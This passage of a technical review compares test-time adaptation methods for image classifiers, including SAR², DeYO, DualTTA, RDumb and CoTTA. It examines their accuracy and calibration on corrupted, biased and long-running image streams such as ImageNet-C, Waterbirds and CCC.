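SAR² adds both properties to SAR's loss as penalties. It keeps a running average feature vector for each predicted class and computes the penalties on these averages. Computing them directly from a batch would cause problems on the streams SAR is meant for. A single image has no correlations to measure, and in a batch of only dogs, a penalty on similar features would push their features apart. SAR² starts updating the model only after it has seen at least 100 classes.

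The two penalties serve different purposes, and both improve accuracy. Averaged over the three settings, the transformer reached 57.1% with SAR, 62.8% with the redundancy penalty added, 61.1% with the inequity penalty, and 64.4% with both. SAR² also uses a learning rate four to five times as high as SAR's, so some of its lead may come from faster adaptation. SAR² took 226 seconds, about twice as long as SAR, and the reset never triggered.

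The closest competitor to SAR² was ReCAP, which replaces the entropy of each sample with a measure of confidence over a region, according to the 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues. On class-ordered images, ReCAP reached 63.0% with the transformer and 45.8% with the ResNet, while SAR² reached 64.6% and 51.7%.

Two further experiments support the idea that collapse starts in the features. In the first, applying the two penalties for six steps before adaptation raised Tent's accuracy from 2.6% to 33.5% on class-ordered images with Gaussian noise. In the second, the redundancy penalty alone, with no entropy loss, raised the transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 52.5%, compared with 47.9% for Tent. With batch normalisation, the penalty alone reached only 32.9%, compared with 42.6% for Tent.

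Niu and colleagues also measured calibration, but for Tent with the inequity penalty, not for SAR². They compared this penalty with information maximisation, an older remedy that encourages an even spread of classes in each batch's average prediction. They tested on one corruption at a time, with shuffled classes.

| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: ECE | ViT-Base: accuracy | ViT-Base: ECE |
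|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 8.4% | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Tent | 25.1% | 48.7% | 47.9% | 22.3% |
| Tent with information maximisation | 38.2% | 20.2% | 53.8% | 8.2% |
| Tent with the inequity penalty | 48.9% | 7.5% | 59.3% | 4.9% |

Information maximisation has the side effect of discouraging confident predictions. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, an even spread gives each class a total probability of only 0.064 across the batch, so the method penalises any confident prediction. The inequity penalty acts on the average feature and doesn't limit the confidence of individual predictions, so its low ECE can't come from such a limit. The low ECE more likely comes from preventing collapse, which almost doubled the ResNet's accuracy and so closed most of the gap between accuracy and confidence.

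## Confident errors that an entropy filter lets through

EATA and SAR exclude inputs from the update when their prediction entropy exceeds a threshold. This removes doubtful predictions, but a wrong answer with 99% confidence has an entropy close to zero and passes the filter. EATA even gives it one of the largest weights. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that such errors are common when a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong features. The paper's method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), adds a second test to the entropy filter.

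### Features that predict the label only in training

A classifier uses whatever helps it predict the training labels. If most butterfly pictures also show flowers, it may learn to look for flowers and then fail on a butterfly picture without any. Lee and colleagues studied two datasets that exaggerate this problem.

Waterbirds combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with separate photographs of water and land. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, while in the test data the background is unrelated to bird type. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and accuracy on the worst group shows how heavily a model relies on the background. ColoredMNIST asks a model to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matches the class in 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so a model that classifies by colour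 does much worse than chance on the test images.

In the worst Waterbirds group, the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. An entropy filter would therefore keep the images that the model gets wrong most often. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that extremely confident predictions depended mainly on the bird when they were right and more on the background when they were wrong, which may explain the low accuracy.

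Lee and colleagues also measured how well entropy ranks the predictions in this group. They accepted predictions from lowest to highest entropy, tracked the error rate among those accepted so far, and averaged it over the whole range. The average was 56.3%. A random order would give roughly the group's overall error rate, which was 35.1% for the source model in their main comparison. If both figures describe the same model, entropy ranked these predictions worse than chance.

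### The condition for a harmful sample

The paper explains these errors with a linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. An input x has a list of features v(x), each between 0 and 1, and its logit is the weighted sum θ · v(x). One step of entropy descent on x changes the weights by

Δθ = c ŷ v(x)

where ŷ is the predicted class and c is a positive number, the learning rate times the two-class push derived earlier. The logit of any other input x′ then changes by c ŷ v(x) · v(x′). Averaging this over the test inputs of each class and subtracting gives the change in the gap between the two classes' mean logits. The proposition calls x harmful if it narrows that gap, which happens when

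ŷ v(x) · (E₊[v] − E₋[v]) < 0

E₊[v] and E₋[v] are the average features of the test inputs whose true labels are +1 and −1. Entropy affects only c, the size of the step, so a harmful sample is still harmful when its entropy is low.

Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1) with two features, a waterbird-like shape with weight 4 and water in the background with weight 6, plus a constant of −3. Suppose also that in the test data waterbirds average 0.8 for shape and 0.3 for water, and landbirds average 0.2 and 0.7, so the differences (waterbirds minus landbirds) are +0.6 and −0.4.

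| Picture | Shape | Water | Confidence in "waterbird" | Entropy | Value of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over water | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.978 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| Waterbird, mostly on land | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.943 | 0.22 | +0.48 |

Both pictures pass EATA's threshold for two classes, 0.28, and the harmful one has the lower entropy.

The example depends on the background's link with the class reversing, as the colour link does in ColoredMNIST. In Waterbirds the link only disappears, so the difference for water is about zero and the harm must arise another way. If a model labels a waterbird on land "landbird", ŷ is −1 and the condition comes to −0.6, because the update lowers the weight on waterbird shape. The proposition covers both cases, but checking it requires the true labels of the test data, which aren't available during use. It also concerns average logits in a linear model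 and doesn't directly predict accuracy.

### A score for dependence on shape

DeYO replaces the condition with a test that needs no labels. Lee and colleagues assume that an object's shape goes with its class in both training and use, so they check whether the prediction depends on shape:

1. The model predicts a class for each image, and DeYO drops images with an entropy above 0.5 log C.
2. It cuts each remaining image into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the patches and runs the model again. This destroys the object's shape but keeps the colours and textures inside each patch.
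3. It measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen. The paper calls this the pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD).
4. It drops images whose PLPD is below a threshold. This is 0.5 for two classes, and 0.2 or 0.3 for ImageNet-C, depending on the setting.
5. It takes a step that lowers the entropy of the remaining images, giving each the weight exp(E0 − H) + exp(PLPD), with E0 at 0.4 log C.

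In the bird example, removing the contribution of shape lowers the model's confidence from 0.978 to 0.953 on the landbird picture and from 0.943 to 0.231 on the waterbird picture. The model therefore updates only on the waterbird picture.

With 1,000 classes, DeYO's entropy limit is 3.45, looser than EATA's 2.76. The shape score compensates by setting a minimum confidence, because a probability can't fall by 0.3 unless it started above 0.3. The even spread over 15 classes that passed EATA's entropy filter therefore fails, while the prediction with 60% on one class, which EATA rejects, can pass. For confident predictions, the entropy term still dominates the weight, since it can reach 15.8 and the shape term never exceeds 2.7.

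The extra forward pass adds little time. On 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, DeYO took 114 seconds, compared with 97 for EATA and 123 for SAR.

### Results on biased and corrupted images

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over corruptions with the model reset before each one, and worst-group accuracy on the two biased datasets.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
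|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 20.1% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 43.1% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 47.8% | 18.0% | 52.4% |
| SAR | 43.9% | 12.4% | 53.4% |
| DeYO | 48.6% | 67.4% | 73.9% |

EATA and SAR did worse than the source model on both biased datasets, and on Waterbirds they did no better than plain Tent despite their entropy filters. DeYO improved on the source model by 9 points on Waterbirds and 47 on ColoredMNIST. However, Lee and colleagues had adjusted DeYO for these tests. They switched off its entropy filter on ColoredMNIST and raised the learning rate fivefold on Waterbirds, where few images passed its filters.

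DeYO leads EATA by only 0.8 points on ImageNet-C, but its lead is larger in the difficult settings that SAR was built for. When images arrived class by class, DeYO reached 62.3% accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 54.8% for SAR. DeYO was still unstable. With a ResNet-50 on class-ordered fog images, it averaged 39.7% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed. On zoom blur it reached 13.2%, below the source model's 24.9%.

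An ablation shows how little the entropy filter adds once the shape score is in place:

| Version | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C class by class, transformer | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 43.1% | 52.7% | 55.3% |
| Entropy filter only | 44.3% | 52.7% | 54.9% |
| Shape filter only | 44.8% | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Both filters | 44.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| DeYO (both filters and weights) | 48.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
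| DeYO without the entropy filter | 48.4% | 61.4% | 76.0% |

On Waterbirds, removing the entropy filter improved DeYO by almost 3 points. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, most of DeYO's gain over Tent came from its sample weights. Those weights also enlarge the updates, so a higher effective learning rate may explain part of that gain.

Predictions can pass both filters and still be wrong. Before adaptation on severe Gaussian noise, 6,392 of 50,000 images passed the entropy limit, and the model had classified 45.6% of them correctly. The shape test then kept 4,966 of the 6,392 for adaptation, and the model had classified 49.1% of those correctly.

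The entropy filter becomes less selective as the model adapts. Over a full run with a ResNet-50 on the same corruption, 33,943 images passed it. DeYO's accuracy was 35.6%, or about 17,800 correct answers, so at least 16,000 of the images that passed were misclassified. The shape test reduced the number used for updates to 25,836, of which at least 8,000 were misclassified. DeYO minimises entropy on all 25,836, which makes the model more confident in its wrong answers too.

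### When shape is the wrong cue

Some correct predictions depend on texture or a small detail. Shuffling the patches leaves these intact, so the prediction barely changes and DeYO discards an image that could have helped adaptation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for other reliable features in the network's intermediate layers.

The results in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* point to the same weakness. On Office-Home, whose styles range from clip art to product photographs, DeYO reached 59.1%, no better than the unadapted model and 2 points below Tent, which uses every image. On PACS it beat Tent by only 0.2 points.

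The best way to destroy shape also depends on the data. Lee and colleagues compared shuffling patches, shuffling individual pixels and covering the centre of the image. Shuffling patches worked best on ImageNet-C, but covering the centre gave a slightly better ranking of the worst group's predictions on Waterbirds, where the birds are always in the middle. Shuffling pixels did worse on both, probably because it destroys the background along with the object.

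### Tuning the entropy threshold

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) found that a stricter entropy threshold did not stop Tent from failing on severe snow images from ImageNet-C. They tuned the threshold by hand so that only a chosen share of images, those with the lowest entropy, entered the update. As with plain Tent, uncertainty dropped quickly, accuracy rose briefly and then fell, and the model ended up giving almost all probability to one class.

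The experiment tested only one corruption, snow, and it was a hard one, since Tent cut a vision transformer's accuracy on it from 24.5% to 10.5%. In the same paper, SAR reached 23.3% and EATA 61.8%. Both filter by entropy, but EATA also has the redundancy filter and the Fisher regulariser. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on an entropy threshold alone, but it doesn't show that every method with such a threshold will collapse.

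Zhang and colleagues also report a false positive rate, which is lower when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. EATA raised the unadapted transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 62.1%, but the false positive rate, averaged over all 15 corruptions, fell only from 67.5% to 65.1%. The model's confidence was therefore hardly better at identifying wrong answers. COME addresses this by changing the loss.

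### Raising entropy on suspect predictions

*Dual Strategies* measured how many of the images that DeYO selects are predicted correctly. On PACS, it reports that DeYO adapted on 28% of the test images and that only 15% were predicted correctly. Both figures appear to be shares of the whole test set, as the corresponding figures for other datasets are, so about 54% of the selected images were right and 46% wrong. The same calculation gives 63% right on Office-Home, 67% on ImageNet-C and 77% on ColoredMNIST. For EATA the shares were 49%, 60% and 68%, so the shape score improves the selection.

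The paper's method, DualTTA, puts some of the suspect predictions to use. It tests each image with two changes. One is DeYO's patch shuffling, which should alter the prediction. The other randomly shifts the mean and spread of the feature channels in one layer, which changes the image's style but should leave the prediction alone. DualTTA then treats two groups differently:

- If the predicted class's probability falls by more than 0.4 after shuffling and by less than 0.7 after the style change, the prediction is likely correct, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
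- If it falls by less than 0.4 after shuffling and by more than 0.7 after the style change, the prediction is likely incorrect, and DualTTA raises its entropy, with half the weight.

DualTTA leaves all other images out of the update. It raises entropy only on fairly confident predictions, since a probability can fall by more than 0.7 only if it started above 0.7. It is the first method described here whose loss can reduce confidence in a suspected error. But raising entropy uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, and that gradient shrinks as confidence approaches 1, so the correction is weakest for the most confident errors. Raising entropy also doesn't indicate which class is correct.

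On ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of the likely-correct group were right and 82% of the likely-incorrect group were wrong. Most predictions on such images are wrong anyway, which makes the 82% less impressive. At the highest severity, the unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalisation misclassified 78% of the images and the vision transformer 64%.

Raising the entropy of suspected errors brought modest gains. Without this step, DualTTA's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.7% on ColoredMNIST and by about half a percentage point on PACS and Office-Home. Adding a similar term to EATA raised its accuracy on Office-Home from 52.3% to 55.7%. The added term applied to low-entropy predictions that strongly resembled EATA's running mean prediction, so it penalised classes the model already predicted too often.

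DualTTA beat DeYO on all four smaller benchmarks, including Office-Home, where it reached 61.5%. In another ablation, the cue mattered more than the number of images. Removing the shuffling test lowered the score by 7.5 points on ColoredMNIST but by only 0.2 on PACS. Removing the style test lowered the PACS score by 1.5 points.

On ImageNet-C, DualTTA was more accurate than EATA with a vision transformer (63.0% against 62.4%) but less accurate with the group-normalised ResNet (41.8% against 45.4%). With that ResNet on class-ordered images, it reached 38.9%, compared with SAR's 45.7%. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether raising entropy improved calibration.

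### Why wrong predictions can still help

*Dual Strategies* counts every misclassified image in the update as misused. An experiment by Press and colleagues casts doubt on this, because Tent kept most of its gain after they removed every image the model had initially classified correctly. Their result also seems to conflict with Niu and colleagues' experiment behind EATA's filter, in which low-entropy images helped most. Both experiments ran Tent on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3.

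Niu and colleagues sorted images by entropy, so their low-entropy images included confident errors, while Press and colleagues removed images based on whether they were classified correctly. By the averages Press and colleagues report, the remaining images had a mean entropy of about 3.65, well above EATA's limit of 2.76. Tent therefore gained 10.5 points from a set in which EATA would have rejected many images.

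This is compatible with Niu and colleagues' result, since they found harm only when images with very high entropy entered the update. Moderately uncertain images can help, though less than confident ones. Confident images can also be the most useful to adapt on and still be replaceable, if other images move the shared parameters in a similar direction. Niu and colleagues also tested on all images, including those used for adaptation, whereas Press and colleagues tested on held-out ones.

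Neither experiment explains why confident errors were so damaging on Waterbirds. A plausible reason is that errors under moderate noise are spread over many classes, so the updates towards wrong classes partly cancel, leaving the shared correction for noise. The errors on Waterbirds all come from predicting the class from the background, and each update strengthens that rule. The takeover by "geyser" in fog fits the same pattern. Repeating the removal experiment on Waterbirds could test this explanation. If it is right, Tent should lose accuracy when it adapts only on misclassified images.

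The share of correct predictions among the selected images would also be a poor measure of a filter, because a set with scattered errors could do less harm than a set with fewer errors that all push the model in the same direction. However, a gain in accuracy from wrong predictions does not mean that calibration improves. At the start of Press and colleagues' experiment, every image in the update pushed the model towards more confidence in a wrong answer.

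## Accuracy and calibration over long test streams

EATA, SAR, DeYO and DualTTA all update the model on some wrong predictions. Most of their tests used 50,000 images per corruption, which may be too few to reveal errors that build up slowly over months of use. Confidence can also drift while accuracy stays the same, so a long test needs to measure both.

### A benchmark with 7.5 million images per run

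Researchers usually make a long stream by joining ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the highest severity into one sequence of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, argue that this sequence is too short to show whether a declining method will level off or collapse. The difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, and each corruption begins abruptly, whereas nightfall or dust on a lens comes on gradually.

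Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and fades one out as the other fades in. They built it in four steps:

1. They gave each corruption finer levels of severity, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. They applied each combination of two corruptions and two severities to 5,000 ImageNet validation images, and recorded how many an unadapted ResNet-50 classified correctly. This took more than 463 million corrupted images.
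3. They chose a target accuracy for each run. To move from one corruption to the next, the run either lowers the old severity or raises the new one by 0.25, whichever keeps the unadapted model's accuracy closer to the target.
4. At each point on this path, the run draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation images, crops and flips them at random, and corrupts them.

The target accuracies are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each difficulty has nine runs of 7.5 million images, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three corruption orders. The validation set has 50,000 photographs, so each one appears about 150 times, with a new crop and usually a different mix of corruptions. Because the difficulty for the unadapted model stays constant, a fall in accuracy during a run points to a change in the model rather than harder images.

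### What the filters and the anchor each do

Press and colleagues tested EATA with and without its Fisher regulariser, a penalty that keeps important weights near their starting values. The version without it, ETA, keeps the entropy filter, sample weights and redundancy filter. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50. The first column shows accuracy on the older sequence, averaged over ten orders of the corruptions.

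| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-time normalisation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the older sequence, ETA seemed to work well and beat EATA by 2 points, because it doesn't constrain its weights. But on CCC-Medium its accuracy was 1.1%, no better than Tent's. Even on CCC-Easy, where it stayed more accurate than the source model, it did slightly worse than test-time normalisation, which takes no gradient steps.

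ETA's collapse on CCC-Medium must have come early. Its accuracy averaged 1.1% over the run, so it can have matched the source model's 17.3% for at most about 6% of the stream, or 480,000 images. Yet ETA didn't collapse over the 750,000 images of the older sequence, so length can't be the only reason the problem didn't appear there. Press and colleagues also point to the older sequence's uneven difficulty. Easy corruptions such as brightness may give a drifting model a chance to recover, while CCC-Medium never gets easier.

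The filters therefore speed up adaptation and can postpone collapse, but they don't prevent it. Over a long stream, most of EATA's accuracy comes from the Fisher regulariser, which is the only difference between ETA (1.1%) and EATA (35.4%). The regulariser also slows adaptation, which explains why EATA does slightly worse on the older sequence.

EATA's anchor penalty doesn't always prevent collapse. With a ViT-B/16 transformer, EATA's accuracy was 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the source model's 42.0%, and 8.6% on CCC-Hard, against 22.0%. Increasing the weight of the penalty didn't stabilise the model. On the older sequence, EATA with the same transformer had scored 44.4% against the source model's 40.1%, so the collapse again appeared only on CCC.

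This result may not hold for every transformer. Tan and colleagues measured 62.6% accuracy for EATA with a ViT-Base model on the 15 corruptions without resets, about 18 points more than Press and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was 0.001 in Tan and colleagues' transformer tests, while Press and colleagues list 0.00025 for EATA.

A slower decline also appears in segmentation. Tan and colleagues ran a model through ten rounds of ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow, without resets. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. EATA's average score over the four conditions started at 56.9% and ended at 56.2%, compared with 56.7% for the source model. By the tenth round, EATA was still ahead of the source model at night but behind it in the other three conditions. Tent fell much further,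 from 56.6% to 48.6%.

### Resetting every 1,000 steps

RDumb minimises the same weighted entropy as ETA, on the same filtered inputs, but restores the source weights every 1,000 steps. With 64 images in a batch, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run. It needs neither a penalty nor images from the source domain.

Periodic resetting works because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and falls slowly. On the four corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 steps, and then lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it. A model that resets every 1,000 steps therefore spends about a fifth of the time regaining accuracy and the rest near its best.

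Press and colleagues chose the reset interval on the same four corruptions, so they didn't tune it on the test data. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. Resetting too often lowers accuracy, but anything from 500 to 2,000 steps works about equally well on these data. RDumb is also robust to a poor entropy threshold. When they raised E0 to 0.7 log C, EATA fell almost to chance at every CCC difficulty, while RDumb did not.

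RDumb was more accurate than EATA on most of the networks tested, but it did not always beat the unadapted source model. On CCC-Medium it beat EATA on seven of nine networks, by 4.5 points on average, and trailed slightly on the other two. On CCC-Hard it was ahead on only five. With one transformer on CCC-Hard, it scored 8.0% against the source model's 9.3%, so even a model that is reset every 1,000 steps can do worse than one that never adapts.

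Resetting only in response to a warning sign would avoid unnecessary resets, but a reliable sign is hard to find. When Press and colleagues ran RDumb without its resets on CCC-Medium, the size of the weights increased throughout adaptation in every layer, but it rose sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

### CoTTA's averaged teacher and random restoring

Wang, Fink and their co-authors, who proposed the continual setting, designed CoTTA for it. CoTTA doesn't minimise entropy directly. It keeps two copies of the source model, a student and a teacher, and does the following for each batch:

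1. The teacher predicts the classes. If the source model's confidence is below a threshold, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of each image.
2. The student takes a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and its own.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. Each new weight is 0.999 times the old one plus 0.001 times the student's.
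4. Each of the student's weights has a 0.1% chance of going back to its value in the source model.

Users normally receive the teacher's predictions. Averaging over many past students should make the teacher steadier than any one of them, and randomly restoring weights should keep some of the original knowledge in the student. At a rate of 0.1%, a weight returns to its source value about once every 1,000 steps. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, CoTTA took 738 seconds to process 50,000 images with a transformer, compared with 129 for Tent.

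CoTTA did well on the older sequence, with 34.0% against 18.0% for the source model, but scored only 7.7% on CCC-Medium. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that the averaged teacher only delays the build-up of errors. If θ₀ are the source weights and θˢᵢ the student's weights after step i, the teacher's weights after n steps are

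θᵗₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱθˢᵢ

With β at 0.999, the source weights' share of the teacher falls to half after 693 steps, fewer than one ImageNet-C corruption takes. After all 15 corruptions, it is less than one hundred-thousandth. By then the teacher is an average of recent students, all of which learned from earlier versions of the teacher, so its mistakes feed back into its weights.

CoTTA's random restoring weakens this argument somewhat, since it keeps feeding source weights into the student and so into the teacher. But Sójka and colleagues found that the best restoring rate depends on the dataset. With the test data repeated 20 times, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.1% with a rate of 10% and 52.7% with no restoring, while accuracy on ImageNet-C was 52.8% with the usual rate and 53.5% with no restoring. When they chose the rate on ImageNet-C and used it everywhere, average accuracy over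 four datasets rose only from 51.2% to 51.6%. Choosing it separately for each dataset, which requires labels, gave 58.1%.

### Freezing the teacher

To fix this, they set β to 1, so that the teacher keeps the source weights throughout. The teacher recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch, and the student supplies the predictions. They applied this change to four existing methods, including CoTTA, AdaContrast and RoTTA, and compared the results with those of other approaches on five long streams. The table shows accuracy with batches of 64 images.

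| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC-Medium | Average of five streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Test-time normalisation | 31.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| SAR | 39.9% | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| EATA | 43.3% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 41.7% | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| CoTTA | 52.8% | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| AdaContrast | 18.8% | 2.4% | 38.2% |
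| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 40.4% | 23.6% | 50.4% |
| RoTTA | 13.2% | 1.1% | 38.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 32.9% | 21.7% | 46.1% |

Across both batch sizes tested, 64 and 10, the four original methods ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases. With a frozen teacher, this happened in three cases.

Freezing the teacher clearly limits the damage, but it is less clear how much adaptation remains. On CCC-Medium, every version with a frozen teacher did worse than test-time normalisation, which involves no learning. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher beat test-time normalisation by 9 points, so the result depends on the data and the method.

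A longer stream does not always lower CoTTA's accuracy. With its ordinary teacher, CoTTA scored 36.8% in a single pass over ImageNet-C and averaged 52.8% over 20 passes, so it kept improving for a long time. Freezing the teacher lowered its accuracy by 17 points. With the ordinary teacher, CoTTA collapsed on CCC-Medium, a stream with half as many images. This may be because the repeated ImageNet-C stream shows the same corrupted images in every pass, while CCC keeps changing the mixture of corruptions. Accuracy on the repeated stream also depends heavily on batch size, and was 3.8% with 10 images per batch instead of 64.

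Sójka and colleagues expect CoTTA to fail eventually on ImageNet-C. They measured the share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share rose with every pass for CoTTA but stayed constant with a frozen teacher. On CIFAR-10-C, a very slowly updated teacher (β = 0.9999) beat the frozen one over 20 passes but eventually fell below it in a 100-pass run. This is good evidence that a test of any fixed length can favour a method that later declines, though it doesn't prove that every averaged teacher must fail.

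Results on segmentation also conflict. In Tan and colleagues' ten rounds of street scenes, CoTTA's scores hardly changed from start to end, and its average of 58.4% was higher than the source model's. But when Sójka and colleagues repeated a simulated drive from day into night 20 times, CoTTA scored 50.9% at its default learning rate, against 58.4% for the source model and 60.8% with a frozen teacher.

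They also criticise periodic resetting. RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, so users at that point get worse predictions than those a few minutes later, and an average over the stream hides this. The best interval is also unlikely to be the same everywhere. However, RDumb had the best average accuracy of any method in their own table with batches of 64, which weakens the objection. With batches of 10, it averaged 46.2%, behind EATA at 47.6% and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher at 48.8%. At that batch size, a reset every 1,000 steps comes after 10,000 images, fewer than the 12,500 that ETA needed to reach its best accuracy in Press and colleagues' test with the larger batches.

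### Calibration with and without resets

These comparisons cover only accuracy. Tan and colleagues also measured calibration, on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and ran most methods both with a reset before each corruption and without any resets. They left Tent out of the runs without resets because its errors accumulate too badly. The source model and test-time normalisation carry nothing over from earlier batches, so their results are the same in both settings.

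| Network and method | Accuracy, with resets | ECE, with resets | Accuracy, no resets | ECE, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: source model | 17.9% | 12.6% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Test-time normalisation | 33.7% | 2.7% | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% | – | – |
| CoTTA | 38.0% | 5.0% | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| SAR | 44.4% | 3.4% | 44.0% | 10.3% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 8.1% | 48.4% | 14.3% |
| ViT-Base: source model | 39.8% | 7.5% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
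| Tent | 53.9% | 8.8% | – | – |
| CoTTA | 54.5% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 27.6% |
| SAR | 55.5% | 5.7% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| EATA | 61.8% | 7.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |

When the ResNet-50 ran without resets, test-time normalisation had by far the lowest ECE. Every method that added gradient steps to normalisation was more accurate but less well calibrated. EATA gained the most accuracy, almost 15 points, but ECE rose from 2.7% to 14.3%, higher than the unadapted model's.

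EATA's ECE of 14.3% can't be compared fairly with Tent's 8.5%, because Tent was reset 14 times and EATA was not. With resets for both, EATA's calibration is about the same as Tent's, and SAR's is much better than either. EATA's accuracy with the ResNet-50 was 48.4% with and without resets, but its ECE was 6 points higher without them. With the transformer, removing the resets doubled EATA's ECE while its accuracy rose slightly. Tracking only accuracy would therefore miss EATA's loss of calibration in the continual setting.

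On Gaussian noise, the first corruption, EATA's ECE was 10.5% with or without resets. Without resets, it was 3.2 points higher on shot noise, the second corruption, 6.2 points higher on the fifth, and 8.3 points higher on JPEG compression, the last. Most of the increase came in the first third of the stream. This is roughly what the Fisher regulariser should produce, since its pull on the weights grows with their distance from the starting point. The regulariser slows the drift in confidence but doesn't reverse it.

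On JPEG-compressed images, EATA's accuracy was 55.4% both with and without resets, but its ECE was 5.6% with resets and 13.9% without. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 61% with resets and 69% without.

Resets would probably help with calibration as well as accuracy. Tan and colleagues reset the model before each corruption, which at 64 images per batch means every 782 steps, slightly more often than RDumb does. Their results therefore suggest that RDumb would avoid most of the extra calibration error. But they tested EATA, which also has the Fisher regulariser, so the evidence for RDumb is indirect.

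Frequent resets don't prevent overconfidence if the objective strongly rewards certainty. MEMO resets after every image, but its objective makes the average prediction over altered copies of that image more certain. Its ECE was 19.5% with the ResNet-50 and 35.6% with the transformer, and the latter was higher than CoTTA's 27.6% after the whole stream.

The differences were smaller on ImageNet-R, where the stream has 30,000 images. EATA raised the transformer's accuracy from 52.5% to 58.2%, while its ECE rose only from 5.0% to 5.8%. SAR raised accuracy to 55.0% and left the ECE almost unchanged at 5.2%. Tent and CoTTA both had an ECE of 7.4%. Over a short stream, then, accuracy can improve without making calibration much worse.

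### Is CoTTA overconfident or underconfident?

CoTTA's ECE grew most, from 5.0% with resets to 29.3% without them. Tan and colleagues describe this as severe overconfidence, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and they don't report average confidence. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, because CoTTA's loss has no built-in push towards certainty. Its gradient vanishes once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and averaging the teacher's predictions over altered images could even make them less certain.

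If a model is underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence. In their results for contrast images near the end of the stream, CoTTA with the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 36.0% and an ECE of 36.0%. If it had been underconfident in every bin, its average confidence would have been almost exactly zero. That is impossible with 1,000 classes, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.1%.

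If every bin were overconfident, the average confidence on these images would be 72%. The same calculation gives 85% for the easier brightness images just before them and 78% for the elastic distortions just after. These values are plausible for a confident model tested on corruptions of varying difficulty. The bins could instead be a mixture of overconfident and underconfident ones, but overconfidence is much more likely. There is less doubt about MEMO, which had an accuracy of 6.8% and an ECE of 24.1% on Gaussian noise, because underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the accuracy.

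The cause of CoTTA's overconfidence is unclear. Relying on the model's own predictions was apparently enough to make T3A overconfident. CoTTA also relies on them, through its teacher, so similar feedback may be responsible.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration concerns the level of confidence, but a user may care more about whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a false positive rate, where lower is better. With a reset before each corruption, EATA had a slightly lower rate than the unadapted source transformer. Without resets, all three adapted models had higher rates (CoTTA 69.9%, EATA 70.3% and Tent 71.8%) than the source model's 68.4%, although they were far more accurate. EATA's accuracy, for instance, was 65.2% against the source model's 39.8%.

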